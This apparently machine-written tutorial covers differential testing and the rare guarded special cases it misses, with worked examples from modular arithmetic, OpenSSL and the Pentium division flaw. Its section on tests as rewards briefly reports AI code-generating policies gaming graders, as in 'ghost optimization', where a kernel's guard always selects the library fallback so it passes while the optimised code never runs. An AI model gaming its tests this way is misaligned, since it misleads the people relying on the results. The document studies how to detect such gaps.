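# Generating differential test inputs that reach rarely triggered special cases

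## Differential testing of code with special cases

In differential testing, a tester runs two programs that should behave alike on the same inputs and compares their outputs. McKeeman (1998) described the method in *Differential Testing for Software* after several years of using it on C compilers at Digital Equipment Corporation. A test is of little use unless someone knows the right answer, and nobody knows in advance what a randomly generated 500-line program should print. Compiling the program with a second compiler and running it gives the tester an answer to compare against, and takes only some computer time.

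In the form of differential testing covered here, one of the two programs is the *candidate*, the code under test, whether a person or a machine wrote it. The other is the *reference*, a trusted implementation whose outputs count as correct. Comparing the two can uncover many errors, but only on inputs that somebody runs. Most real programs contain code that executes only for particular values, and an error there can go undetected through millions of tests that don't include those values.

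### From input to verdict

A single differential test runs one input through the candidate and the reference and compares the outputs. The inputs come from a *generator*, usually a program that draws them at random, and much of the work goes into making them valid. A compiler fed random characters rarely gets past the stage that splits text into words, so McKeeman worked up through seven levels of input quality. The top level consisted of programs that obey the C standard when they run, resemble real code and print enough of their variables for a difference to show. *DIFUZZI* (2026) describes a newer tool that scores how closely candidate programs match a reference. The tool first checks its generator by feeding it 100 random byte strings and confirming that each resulting input is valid for the reference. It then compares programs, by default until it has 1,000 distinct inputs or 60 seconds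 have passed.

For integers or text the comparison rule can be plain equality. Floating-point numbers, which hold a fixed number of digits, need something looser. Each addition rounds its result, so adding the same thousand numbers in a different order can change the last digits, and a *kernel* (a small program that runs in parallel on a graphics processor, or GPU) rarely adds in the same order as a simple loop. Testers therefore allow a *tolerance*. A common rule passes the candidate if, for every number in the output,

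|candidate − reference| ≤ absolute tolerance + relative tolerance × |reference|.

Shah and Shrestha (2026), in *A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels*, report that the usual test for kernels written by language models sets both tolerances to 10⁻² and runs a handful of random inputs of one fixed size. A kernel can therefore return 0 wherever the right answer is 0.005 and still pass. Their own bound, based on how rounding errors build up in a sum, is about 4ε√N times the scale of the data, where N is the number of terms and ε is the relative precision of the number format. For 4,096 terms in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic and data of scale 1, the bound is roughly 0.00003, about 300 times tighter than the usual tolerance. Veit (2026), in *Kernel Contracts*, warns against setting the tolerance to the measured error of an existing implementation, because the test then only checks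 whether a kernel is more accurate than that implementation.

The last step is to decide whether a difference is an error. The C standard leaves some choices to the compiler, so two compilers can produce different results and both be right. McKeeman reran each suspicious program with a check around every arithmetic operator and discarded programs that broke the standard, for instance by shifting a number further than its own width. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) makes a similar distinction for bug fixes. A difference is the strongest evidence of an error when the input meets the task's preconditions and the expected output follows from the requirement. Otherwise, someone should investigate it.

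A difference between new code and its reference can come from a bug in the reference, so the reference's correctness is only a working assumption. *WFDB-x* (2026) describes how developers rewrote a C package for physiological signals in seven programming languages and compared the new versions with the original on randomly generated records. The mistake was in the new code when only some of the seven versions differed from the C programs, and in the original when all seven agreed with one another and differed from C. The bugs in the original included reads of uninitialised or freed memory and integer overflows.

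### Guards, special cases and fallbacks

A *special case* is code that runs only when a condition, its *guard*, is true. The *fallback* is the general code that runs when the guard is false. Correct programs contain many special cases, often because a faster method is available for certain inputs. Others protect accuracy. For example, computing log(1 + x) directly for a very small x loses most of the digits of x in the addition, so numerical libraries use another formula for such x.

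Other special cases guard an operation against values for which it is undefined. McKeeman lists the compiler test `x != 0 ? x/x : 1`, where the condition prevents division by zero. The expression equals 1 for any integer x, but a compiler still produced an incorrect answer for it.

When the guard is there for speed, the fallback can usually handle the special inputs too, only more slowly. In that case, removing a correct special case would change only the running time. But the special case adds a second method for a problem the program could already solve, and it runs on fewer inputs than the fallback, so ordinary use and testing exercise it less.

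### An example: multiplication modulo 2³¹ − 1

The two C functions below compute the remainder when a × b is divided by m. All three arguments are unsigned 32-bit integers, m is not zero, and the product takes up to 64 bits. M is 2³¹ − 1, or 2,147,483,647.

```c
#define M 0x7fffffffu

uint32_t reference(uint32_t a, uint32_t b, uint32_t m) {
    return (uint64_t)a * b % m;
}

uint32_t candidate(uint32_t a, uint32_t b, uint32_t m) {
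    uint64_t p = (uint64_t)a * b;
    if (m == M) {                           /* guard */
        uint64_t x = (p & M) + (p >> 31);   /* first fold */
        x = (x & M) + (x >> 31);            /* second fold */
        if (x > M) x -= M;                  /* should be x >= M */
        return x;
    }
    return p % m;                           /* fallback */
}
```

The special case replaces a division, which is slow, with shifts and additions. Split the product into its low 31 bits, l, and its remaining high bits, h, so that p = h × 2³¹ + l. Since 2³¹ is M + 1, this equals h × M + (h + l), and the sum h + l leaves the same remainder as p. The trick is an old one. Ahle, Knudsen and Thorup (2020), in *The Power of Hashing with Mersenne Primes*, trace its use in hashing to 1979 and name the remainder operation as the main bottleneck that it removes. (A Mersenne prime is a prime one less than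 a power of two, as M is.)

Folding shrinks a number but does not always reduce it fully. *Random numbers for large scale distributed Monte Carlo simulations* shows that, for this same modulus, one fold leaves a value below 2M when both factors are below M. If that value is at least M, subtracting M once completes the reduction. The candidate accepts any 32-bit factors, so it needs a second fold, after which x is at most M + 3 and one subtraction is again enough.

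The comparison is wrong only when x equals M. A nonzero product never folds to 0, because the sum of two non-negative numbers is 0 only if both are. A nonzero multiple of M therefore ends up as M. With the correct comparison, the code would subtract M and return 0. The candidate subtracts M only when x is greater than M, so it returns M.

Take a = M and b = 1. The product is 2,147,483,647, which in binary is 31 ones. Its low 31 bits are the whole number and its high bits are 0, so the first fold gives M + 0 = M, and the second fold does the same. The candidate returns 2,147,483,647 and the reference returns 0. Inputs on either side give no hint of trouble:

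| a | b | Product | After first fold | After second fold | Candidate | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M − 1 | 1 | M − 1 | M − 1 | M − 1 | M − 1 | M − 1 |
| M | 1 | M | M | M | **M** | **0** |
| M | 2 | 2M | M | M | **M** | **0** |
| M + 1 | 1 | M + 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The candidate is wrong exactly when m is M, one factor is M or 2M, and the other factor is not 0. This is because M is prime, so it divides a product only if it divides one of the factors, and its only nonzero multiples that fit in 32 bits are M and 2M.

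### The input contract

Whether this is an error depends on the *input contract*, which states the inputs the candidate must handle correctly. If the contract allows every 32-bit a and b and every nonzero m, the candidate is wrong. But many modular arithmetic routines require a and b to be less than m. With m = M, both factors then lie between 0 and M − 1, where the only multiple of M is 0. Their product is either 0, which the candidate handles correctly, or not a multiple of M. No valid input triggers the error under this contract, and the disagreement at a = M, b = 1 falls outside it.

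Working code relies on restrictions of this kind. Some versions of the Park–Miller random number generator use the same two folds with no final comparison, and they are correct because neither the multiplier nor the generator's current value is ever a multiple of M. The caller's requirements for the output also matter. Ahle and colleagues point out that folding yields an equivalent value, but not necessarily the smallest one. A caller that needs only an equivalent value could accept M in place of 0.

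People seldom write down the contract for a GPU kernel. Veit argues that two kernels can then disagree with no way to determine which is wrong, and proposes written contracts that include a precondition on the inputs, the required relation between output and reference, a tolerance and a procedure for measuring it. Shah and Shrestha use the reference's behavior as the contract. Each kernel they examined is supposed to be a drop-in replacement for a module in PyTorch, a widely used neural network library, so they require it to match the module's behavior, including on inputs that contain infinities or NaN ("not a number", the result of operations such as 0/0).

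The choice greatly affects how many kernels count as broken. Shah and Shrestha audited 2,638 machine-written kernels that had passed another system's tests, and found that 39.5% were broken in ways that no tolerance could excuse. Most of these failed one check because they returned an ordinary number where the module returns a NaN or an infinity. Without that check, the figure is 8.7%. One of Veit's sample contracts, which covers the numerical accuracy of an attention kernel, allows only finite inputs. Under a precondition like that, most of the 39.5% would not count as errors. Requiring a drop-in replacement to reproduce NaNs and infinities is reasonable, since a NaN is often a sign that a computation has failed, and the replacement hides that sign. But this is one interpretation of correctness, and a kernel's author may never have agreed to it.

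### Tests as rewards

Developers now also use differential tests to train models that write code. In reinforcement learning, a *policy* is a model that training adjusts to earn more *reward*, a number that scores each attempt. Here the policy writes candidate code, and the test results determine its reward.

Tehrani, Emara and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation*, trained OpenAI's GPT-5 to write GPU kernels. Their grader runs each kernel and a PyTorch reference on inputs sampled from the problem's specification. If the kernel fails to compile, or any number in its output is off by 10⁻³ or more, the reward is 0. A kernel that passes every test earns about 0.5 if it is as fast as code from PyTorch's own compiler, and the reward rises towards 1 as the kernel gets faster. After training, the model wrote a correct kernel at the first attempt for 77.0% of problems,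 up from 43.7%.

*MusaCoder* (2026) also counts speed only after every check has passed, but gives partial credit for passing some of the tests. *Multi-turn RL with Structural and Performance Aware Rewards for CUDA Kernel Generation* (2026) scales the penalty for wrong outputs by the share of tests passed. *DRTriton* (2026) uses five random test cases to determine correctness. In each design, the correctness score depends on which inputs the grader runs, so an error that doesn't change the output on any of those inputs doesn't lower the policy's reward.

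Guards appear in these kernels as well. Tehrani and colleagues found candidates whose guard always selected the fallback, an existing PyTorch operator, so the output was correct but the optimised code never ran. They call this "ghost optimization". Comparing outputs cannot reveal it, so they screen for it by analysing the source code and using a second language model as a judge.

### Two ways a guard can go wrong

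An input *reaches* a branch if it makes the branch run, and it *exposes* an error if the outputs of the candidate and the reference then visibly differ. A differential test can miss wrong code in a guarded branch either because no input reaches the branch or because the inputs that reach it don't expose the error.

The special case for m = M may never run during testing. If the generator draws m at random from all 32-bit values, it will hardly ever pick M, and the candidate will keep returning the fallback's correct answer. *Code Generation by Differential Test Time Scaling* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a basic difficulty of the method, since random inputs often exercise only the common paths through a program and miss errors in deeply nested branches.

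A fault in a special case can also go undetected when the tests run the faulty code but their inputs don't reveal the fault. If a tester fixes m at M and draws a and b at random, every test executes the faulty comparison, but the outputs differ only if a or b is exactly M or 2M. A tester who records which lines ran will see that the special case is well covered and may conclude that it is correct. Making the guard true ensures that the faulty code runs, but revealing the fault also requires particular values of the other arguments.

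OpenSSL, a cryptographic library widely used on web servers, once contained an error of the second kind. In *Practical realisation and elimination of an ECC-related software bug attack*, Brumley, Barbosa and colleagues analysed version 0.9.8g, which had fast special methods for reducing products modulo several standard primes. For one 256-bit prime, the code kept only the lowest 256 bits of an intermediate value, so the result was wrong when the true value fell outside that range. Every multiplication modulo that prime used the faulty method, but for random inputs the chance of a wrong result was below 10 × 2⁻²⁹, or about 1 in 54 million, too rare for the library's random tests to catch. A user reported the bug in 2007, and version 0.9.8h corrected it. Brumley and colleagues later showed that an attacker could exploit it to recover a vulnerable server's private key with 633 queries. They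 also studied the arithmetic to work out how to construct factors that should trigger the error every time. These factors have the top 32 bits set to ones, a small fixed term added lower down, and the last 31 bits filled at random.

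## How often random inputs reach a guarded branch

A tester who knows how likely one random input is to trigger an error can calculate how many tests are needed to find it. The same calculation in reverse shows how high the error rate could still be after a series of tests finds no errors. Both results depend on the distribution from which the generator draws its inputs, so an error that appears within seconds under one distribution may never appear under another.

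### Misses, waiting times and the rule of three

Suppose each random input has probability p of triggering some event, such as making a guard true or exposing an error. One input misses the event with probability 1 − p. If the generator draws its inputs independently, these probabilities multiply, so the chance that all n inputs miss is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

If one input in 1,000 triggers an event, 100 random tests miss it 90% of the time, 1,000 miss it 37% of the time, and 3,000 miss it 5% of the time.

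If each test reaches the branch with probability p, the average number of tests up to and including the first hit is 1/p. To see why, call this average W. The tester runs one test, and if it misses, which happens with probability 1 − p, the tester needs an average of W more tests. So W = 1 + (1 − p)W, which gives W = 1/p. The actual number of tests varies widely. When p is small, a tester who runs 1/p tests still has a 37% chance of never reaching the branch, and needs about 3/p tests to bring that chance down to 5%.

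Ravuri and Amarasinghe (2025), in *Eliminating Hallucination-Induced Errors in LLM Code Generation with Functional Clustering*, use the miss formula to judge whether machine-written programs behave alike. They have a language model write test inputs, then group together the programs whose outputs agree on all of them. They expect a few hundred tests to be enough because they think most real defects affect "a sizable slice of the input space". That is enough for a difference that affects 1% of inputs, which 300 independent tests miss only 5% of the time. But an error behind a narrow guard can easily affect just one input in a million, and 300 tests would miss it 99.97% of the time.

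Usually the tester doesn't know p and has only a count of n clean tests. A cautious estimate is the value of p that would give n clean tests only a 5% chance, which is the solution of (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996, and for small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. This is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after n clean tests, and statisticians call the approximation the *rule of three*. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons who report a series of operations without complications, if n is above 30.

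*Estimating Correctness Without Oracles in LLM-Based Code Generation* (Valentin, Madadi and colleagues, 2025) gives the number of tests that must all pass to rule out a failure rate above ε as log(δ)/log(1 − ε), where δ is the accepted chance of being wrong. Ruling out a failure rate above 1 in 1,000 with 95% confidence takes 2,995 passing tests. At the same confidence level, passing the five random test cases that decide correctness in DRTriton's training rules out only failure rates above 45%, even if the draws are independent.

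The 95% means that if the true failure rate were above the bound, n tests would all pass at most 5% of the time. To say how probable it is that this candidate's failure rate is low, the tester must also say how plausible each rate was before testing. Böhme's *STADS* (2018) mentions a formula of Laplace's that puts the chance of the next test failing at 1/(n + 2). The formula follows if every failure rate from 0 to 1 was equally plausible before testing. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that different supposedly neutral starting points can lead to conflicting advice when an event has never occurred, and recommends using all the information available. When a tester can see a narrow guard in the source code, that information includes the guard, which Laplace's formula ignores.

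The rule of three assumes that the tester draws inputs independently from one fixed distribution and doesn't change the candidate during testing. It also assumes that the comparison detects every failure. Böhme (2018), in *Assurance in Software Testing*, points out that statistical guarantees cover only the errors a test can recognise, so they don't cover a wrong number within the tolerance.

Above all, the bound holds only for the distribution sampled. More elaborate methods share this restriction. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) develops bounds on the chance of a kind of failure not yet seen, and these bounds remain valid no matter when the tester stops. They still apply to only one target distribution, such as the uniform distribution over 4,961 recorded sessions used in one experiment.

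### The multiplication example with uniform inputs

The faulty routine for multiplication modulo M = 2³¹ − 1 shows how quickly small probabilities combine. Suppose the generator draws a, b and m uniformly from all 32-bit values. The guard `m == M` is true for one value in 2³², or about one in 4.3 billion. Once it is true, the outputs differ only if one factor is M or 2M and the other is not 0. Of the 2⁶⁴ pairs of factors, 2³⁴ − 8 satisfy this, which is a fraction of about 2⁻³⁰. The generator draws the arguments independently, so the chance that one test exposes the error is

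2⁻³² × 2⁻³⁰ = 2⁻⁶².

Because one random draw must satisfy both conditions at once, the mean wait is 2⁶² tests, or about 146 years at a billion tests a second. A tester who could satisfy the conditions separately would need only seconds. At the same rate, drawing m = M takes 4.3 seconds on average, and drawing a suitable pair of factors with m fixed at M takes about 1.1 seconds.

In this example, the candidate returns a wrong result for more than 17 billion different inputs, though these are a tiny proportion of all possible inputs. A billion tests without a failure would give an upper bound of 3 in a billion on its failure rate. That bound would be correct, since the true rate is far lower, but the candidate would still be wrong on all of those inputs.

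### How the form of a guard affects its probability

The chance that a guard is true depends on both the condition and the generator. These are typical cases:

| Guard | Random inputs | Chance that the guard is true |
|---|---|---|
| `m == M` | One uniform 32-bit integer | 1 in 4.3 billion |
| `a < 1000` | One uniform 32-bit integer | 1 in 4.3 million |
| `a == 0 && b == 0` | Two uniform 32-bit integers | 1 in 1.8 × 10¹⁹ |
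| `a == b` | Two uniform 32-bit integers | 1 in 4.3 billion |
| List is already sorted | Ten different items in random order | 1 in 3.6 million |
| 4 × 4 matrix is symmetric | Uniform 32-bit entries | 1 in 2¹⁹² |

An equality guard on a wide integer is hard to satisfy because only one of the many possible values passes. Böhme mentions the common case of file formats that begin with a "magic number". If those bytes are wrong, the program rejects the file and most of its code never runs.

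A range guard can be much easier to satisfy, but the generator matters as much as the width of the range. For example, a special formula for log(1 + x) when x is close to 0 might have the guard |x| < 2⁻²⁰. If the generator draws x uniformly between −1 and 1, the guard is true about once in a million tests. If it fills the 32 bits of a floating-point number at random, the guard is true 42% of the time, because some of those bits store the exponent, and 107 of the 256 possible exponent values represent numbers that small.

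When a conjunction guards a branch, a test reaches the branch only if every condition is true. If the conditions depend on independent inputs, their probabilities multiply, so sixteen conditions that are each true half the time are all true in about one of every 65,536 random tests. Multiplying can give the wrong probability when conditions depend on the same input. For example, a random integer is divisible by 4 a quarter of the time and by 8 an eighth of the time. Multiplying gives a thirty-second for both, but the correct probability is an eighth because every multiple of 8 is also a multiple of 4.

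Relations between inputs are easy to overlook because each input can look ordinary by itself. Any value of `a` satisfies `a == b` if `b` matches it. A fast method for symmetric matrices needs six such matches in a 4 × 4 matrix and 45 in a 10 × 10 one, so a generator that fills in each entry independently will almost never run it. Drawing the values from a smaller set makes matches much more likely. If `a` and `b` both come from a list of 100 numbers, they match about once in 100 tests.

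### Execution, infection and propagation

Voas and Miller, in *Improving the Software Development Process Using Testability Research*, list three things that must happen in order before a program fails. An input must execute the fault, the fault must put a wrong value into the program's state (*infection*), and the wrong value must affect the output (*propagation*). The chance that a test exposes the fault is therefore

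P(execution) × P(infection, given execution) × P(propagation, given infection).

In the multiplication example, execution requires m = M and has a probability of 2⁻³². Infection requires x to equal M when the program reaches the faulty comparison, which has a probability of about 2⁻³⁰. Propagation is certain because the function returns x directly. A longer calculation could still hide the error. If the caller adds 5 to the result and correctly reduces the sum modulo M, it gets 5 whether the function returned 0 or M. Voas and Miller single out `a mod b`, with a much larger than b, as an operation that tends to hide faults because many values of a give the same result.

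Their method, called PIE, estimates each probability by experiment, using inputs drawn from a chosen distribution:

- For execution, the analyst adds a print command at a location in the code and counts the share of runs that trigger it.
- For infection, the analyst makes a *mutant*, a copy of the program with one deliberate small fault, and counts how often the changed location produces a different state. If 345 of 1,000 executions do, the estimate is 0.345.
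- For propagation, the analyst pauses the program just after the location, replaces a variable's value with a random one, and lets the program continue. If the output changes in 3 of 10 trials, the estimate is 0.3.

PIE needs no reference, because it compares the program only with altered versions of itself. Voas and Miller hoped to combine its results with ordinary random testing. If any fault in a program would cause at least a certain failure rate, and a long series of tests without failures shows that the actual rate is lower, the program probably has no fault. They described the idea as experimental and had not yet shown that industrial programs could meet its requirements. The idea also assumes that the program has exactly one fault, equally likely to be at any location.

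A narrow guard undermines the argument, because a fault behind it can have an extremely low failure rate. That rate would also be hard to measure with PIE. In a million uniform runs of the multiplication routine, the special case would almost certainly never execute, so the analyst would estimate its execution probability as 0 and have no runs from which to estimate infection or propagation.

### Inputs that resemble ordinary use

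Uniform inputs seldom resemble the ones a program receives in practice, so testers often use *distribution-matched inputs*, drawn to resemble ordinary use or the examples supplied with a task. These inputs are the right ones for estimating how often users will see a failure. Valentin and colleagues distinguish the chance that a generated program differs from a correct one on at least one input from the chance that it gives a wrong answer on a typical input. Sampling can estimate the second, but no general procedure can decide whether two programs agree on every input. A program that passes on typical inputs may therefore still be wrong on others.

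How inputs are generated can determine whether tests reach a guarded branch at all. Suppose every example of the multiplication task uses m = 1,000,000,007, a prime common in programming contests, and the generator imitates the examples. The guard `m == M` then has probability zero. The miss formula gives (1 − 0)ⁿ = 1, so no number of tests will reach the special case. Testers who see no failures can correctly predict that callers who use this modulus will see no errors, but they learn nothing about what callers who use M will see. Attackers also choose inputs without regard to ordinary use, as Brumley and colleagues did with OpenSSL.

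More refined estimates also depend on the choice of distribution. One method, which goes back to Good and Turing, estimates the chance that the next observation will be of a new kind as the number of kinds seen exactly once divided by the number of observations. Böhme applies it to fuzzers, tools that generate test inputs automatically, counting each branch or error as a kind. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026), in *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect*, apply the same fraction to reports from users. They stress that their result describes how people use the software, whereas a fuzzer's result describes a machine's random choices.

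This fraction is also weak evidence about a single rare branch. A million uniform tests of the multiplication routine would almost certainly all run the fallback. No branch would have appeared exactly once, so the estimated chance of finding a new one would be 0. The fraction, which Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas call an upper bound, is one only on average. In their simulation of 20 equally common defects and 25 reports, the estimate was at least as high as the true value in 53% of samples.

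### The Pentium division flaw

The division error in Intel's Pentium processor shows how much the hit rate can vary with the inputs. In 1994 the mathematician Thomas Nicely was using a Pentium, then new, to study prime numbers. His program also computed known quantities, such as the number of primes below a given limit. Dr. Dobb's reported that on 13 June one of these values disagreed with the published figure. Nicely first found an unrelated bug in his compiler, and only later traced wrong results to the processor's division instruction.

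The Pentium computes a quotient one base-4 digit at a time, choosing each digit q from −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2. It looks up q in a 2,048-entry table using the leading bits of the divisor d and the current remainder p, then computes the next remainder as 4(p − qd). Edelman (1997), in *The Mathematics of the Pentium Division Bug*, shows that every remainder must stay between −8d/3 and 8d/3. In the flawed chips, five entries that should have held 2 held 0. A division that used one of these entries subtracted 0 instead of 2d, which left a remainder too large for later digits to correct.

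Intel blamed a script that had left entries out of the table. In *Intel's $475 million error*, Shirriff (2024) examined the chip under a microscope and found 16 missing entries, 11 of which have no effect. The pattern of missing entries fits a misplaced table boundary better than a copying error, so he argues that the designers drew the boundary in the wrong place.

The table works like a set of guards, though there is no `if` statement, because a wrong entry affects only the divisions that look it up. If divisions used all the entries equally often, about one in 12 would hit a bad entry during its 34 steps. Only about one random division in 9 billion actually goes wrong. Edelman proves that a division can reach a bad entry only from the entry directly below it, and only if six particular bits of the divisor are all ones. The divisor must also fall in one of the five affected columns, and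 only about one random divisor in 205 meets both requirements. Further conditions on the bits of the dividend and divisor account for the rest of the rarity.

The published rates differ enormously because they are based on different inputs. Pratt (1995), in *Anatomy of the Pentium Bug*, counted errors for random operands and then tried less random ones. In one experiment he started with the number 1 and repeatedly combined earlier results by random arithmetic. In another he divided small whole numbers after subtracting a millionth from each. IBM Research (1994) simulated spreadsheet calculations with amounts in dollars and cents. Gwennap, in *How Bad Is the Pentium FPU Bug?*, reported engineer Tim Coe's estimate for divisors just below certain integers.

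| Operands | Rate of wrong divisions | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Random single-precision numbers | 1 in 40 billion | Pratt |
| Random double-precision numbers | 1 in 9 billion | Pratt |
| Simulated spreadsheet values | 1 in 100 million | IBM Research |
| Results of random arithmetic starting from 1 | 1 in 4 million | Pratt |
| Divisors just below 3, 9, 15, 21 or 27 | 1 in 200,000 | Gwennap |
| Integers up to 100, each less a millionth | 1 in 400, counting only relative errors of at least a millionth | Pratt |

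IBM's researchers got their figure by multiplying two estimates, that one divisor in 1,000 could cause an error and that one numerator in 100,000 would then trigger it. Rounding makes such divisors common in everyday arithmetic. For example, a computer that calculates 4.1 − 1.1 gets a number slightly below 3, whose binary form contains a long string of ones.

Intel estimated that a typical spreadsheet user would encounter an error once in 27,000 years, while IBM estimated once in 24 days. The estimates differ partly because the companies used different error rates and partly because Intel assumed 1,000 divisions a day and IBM assumed 4.2 million. Gwennap objected that most of IBM's 4.2 million divisions would repeat earlier ones with the same operands. Repeats don't improve the chance of finding the flaw, because it gives the same result every time for the same operands. He also noted that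 IBM had ignored how often people divide by whole numbers, which cannot trigger the error directly, and he treated IBM's rate as an extreme upper limit.

Random testing on the finished chip could have found the flaw, even at a rate of one in 9 billion. Pratt puts the mean wait at 75 minutes of continuous division. On a simulation running a million times slower, it would be about 143 years. A user named Andreas Kaiser tried about 25 billion random arguments on his own machine (quoted in Coe, 1994). Shirriff reports that Kaiser found 23 numbers whose reciprocals came out wrong, and that Coe worked out the division method from their bit patterns. Coe's model led to the discovery of much larger errors than Nicely's, including 4195835/3145727, which is wrong in the fifth significant digit.

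### What outputs alone can settle

A finite set of tests can prove that a candidate equals its reference only if it includes every valid input. If the tests leave out even one valid input, a candidate that differs from the reference only on that input will pass them all.

Choosing each input based on earlier results doesn't avoid the problem. Until the tester tries z, g returns exactly what the reference returns, so the results contain no clue to where z is. If z is equally likely to be any of N inputs, n tests on different inputs find it with probability n/N. With three 32-bit arguments, running a billion tests a second for a year would have about a 4 in 10 trillion chance of finding z.

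Testing every input settles the question, and this is practical for small functions. At a billion tests a second, a function of one 32-bit integer takes 4.3 seconds, while the multiplication routine would take 2.5 trillion years. Testing fewer inputs can also be enough if the tester knows what kind of function the candidate computes. For example, two polynomials of degree at most d are identical if they agree at d + 1 different points. But the tester has to establish from the code that the candidate is a polynomial, because a finite set of outputs can't show this.

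In a related argument that Böhme discusses, the computer scientist John Rushby says engineers can test a bridge at a few critical points because its behaviour changes continuously between them, whereas software can behave quite differently on neighbouring inputs. Böhme replies that statistical methods don't assume continuity, and that typical programs don't resemble the invented examples in which a branch has a vanishingly small probability. He is right about continuity when the goal is to estimate failure rates under a given distribution, but a low failure rate doesn't establish equivalence. His point about typical programs is reasonable in general, but it gives little assurance about a particular candidate with a guard like `m == M`.

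Someone who reads the code doesn't have to find the guard by chance. After seeing `m == M`, they can set m to M, which cuts the mean wait for the multiplication error from 146 years to about a second. If they also notice that the comparison matters when x equals M, they can try a = M and b = 1 and expose the error with one test. Knowing the implementation also helps with the Pentium. Edelman describes a tester by William Kahan that concentrates on operands near the table's boundaries, and a method by Randal Bryant that checks the table itself.

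A mistaken reading can also lead testers to miss an error. Pratt points out that people who believe a table entry is unreachable won't write a test for it, while random inputs still have some chance of reaching it.

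## Listing the guards and testing their boundary values

Random tests are a useful first step even for a tester who plans to read the code. They show which branches random inputs reach, so the tester can focus on reading the others.

### A random baseline

The tester adds a counter to each branch of the candidate and runs it on, say, a million random inputs. The C compilers GCC and Clang can insert the counters automatically. For the multiplication routine with uniform inputs, the counters will almost certainly show that `m == M` was false every time.

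The tester can then fix m at M and repeat the run. The final subtraction in the special case almost certainly still doesn't run, because x exceeds M for only about one random pair of factors in two billion. A line counter would miss this because the subtraction is on the same line as its comparison, but a tool that counts both outcomes of each condition would show that `x > M` was never true.

Low counts deserve attention too. A branch that ran in only 12 of a million tests has been tested only 12 times. If all 12 passed, they rule out, with 95% confidence, only failure rates above 22% among the inputs that reach the branch.

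Counters miss choices that the code makes without branching, such as lookups in the Pentium's division table. Table lookups and calls to functions such as `min` and `max` therefore also belong on the tester's list.

### Making an inventory of guards

The next step is to go through the source and write down every comparison and every constant. Comparisons appear in `if` statements, loop conditions, `switch` cases and conditional expressions such as `x != 0 ? x/x : 1`. For each one, the tester notes which inputs affect it and how often it was true in the baseline. What the guard tests then determines which inputs to try:

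| What the guard tests | Example | Values to try |
|---|---|---|
| A constant | `m == M` | M − 1, M and M + 1 |
| The edge of a range | `a < 1000` | 999, 1000 and 1001 |
| A relation between inputs | `a == b` | Any a, with b set to a − 1, a and a + 1 |
| A size or shape | Row length is a multiple of 256 | Lengths 0, 1, 255, 256 and 257 |
| A type | Input uses 16-bit floating point | The same values in each permitted format |

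The multiplication routine has two guards. The tester can satisfy `m == M` directly, because m is an argument. For the other, `x > M`, the code computes x from the factors a and b, so the tester has to work out which factors produce a given x. Setting b to 1 makes this easy for values up to M, since x then equals a. Making x equal to M + 1 takes a much less obvious pair of factors, which the tester can find with a solver (a program that finds values satisfying a formula).

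### Why errors gather at boundaries

*Boundary-value analysis* means testing at the edge of a range and immediately on either side. Sarkar (2026), in *Test-Input Generation for Tensor Programs*, traces it to Glenford Myers's 1979 book *The Art of Software Testing* and says that defects are densest at the edges between groups of inputs.

One reason is that a small mistake in a comparison often changes its result only at the edge. The conditions `x > M` and `x >= M` agree for every x except M, so a test with any other x cannot distinguish them. For integers, three values are enough to tell all six comparison operators apart:

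| Condition | x = c − 1 | x = c | x = c + 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| `x < c` | true | false | false |
| `x <= c` | true | true | false |
| `x == c` | false | true | false |
| `x != c` | true | false | true |
| `x >= c` | false | true | true |
| `x > c` | false | false | true |

The three values also reveal a constant that is off by one. If a programmer writes `x < c - 1` instead of `x < c`, the condition is false at `c - 1` when it should be true.

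A differential test can detect a wrong branch only if it changes the output. Suppose the routine's guard were `m >= M`. With m = M + 1, the code would fold as if the modulus were M, so a = M + 1, b = 1 would return 1 instead of 0. But if a guard chooses between two methods that both work near the boundary, choosing the wrong one affects only the speed.

For floating-point numbers, the neighbours of a constant are the next representable numbers above and below it, which the C function `nextafter` returns. Their distance from the constant depends on its size. For example, the guard |x| < 2⁻²⁰ for log(1 + x) has an edge at 2⁻²⁰, where the next 32-bit number up is 2⁻⁴³ away and the next one down is 2⁻⁴⁴ away. Adding and subtracting 1, as for integers, would give values too far from this edge to test it.

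### Building a value pool

Working out inputs for each guard takes time, and a tester may overlook a guard. A cheaper method is to collect likely boundary values in a *value pool* and try them in every argument. A basic pool for integers contains:

- each constant in the source, with its two neighbours
- zero
- the smallest and largest values of the type, with their neighbours
- every power of two, with its neighbours.

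Powers of two are worth including because programmers often use them as limits, buffer sizes and masks, and because arithmetic overflows there.

For unsigned 32-bit integers, the powers of two from 1 to 2³¹ and their neighbours give 93 distinct values, including 0. The top of the range adds 2³² − 1 and 2³² − 2. The multiplication routine's constants, M and the shift distance 31, and their neighbours add only M − 1 and 30, because the rest are already in the pool. The pool therefore has 97 values.

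Both M and 2M are among them. If the tester draws a, b and m independently from the pool, leaving out 0 for m, then m equals M once in 96 draws. Of the 97² = 9,409 pairs of factors, 96² contain no zero, and 94² of those contain neither M nor 2M. The remaining 96² − 94² = 380 pairs expose the error once m is M. The chance that one test exposes it is

1/96 × 380/9,409 ≈ 1/2,377.

About 7,100 tests give a 95% chance of finding the error. The tester could also run all 903,264 combinations, which takes about a millisecond at a billion tests a second.

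Drawing every argument from the pool has a drawback, because some errors need a special value in one argument and an ordinary value in another. Many generators therefore mix the two. If each argument comes from the pool half the time and is uniform otherwise, the odds for this error remain good:

| How the tester draws a, b and m | Chance that one test exposes the error |
|---|---|
| All uniform | 1 in 4.6 × 10¹⁸ |
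| Each from the pool with probability one half | 1 in 9,409 |
| All from the pool | 1 in 2,377 |

M happens to be one less than 2³¹, so the pool would have contained it even if the tester hadn't read the source. If the special case were for the contest prime 1,000,000,007, no general-purpose rule would produce the constant, and the tester would have to take it from the code.

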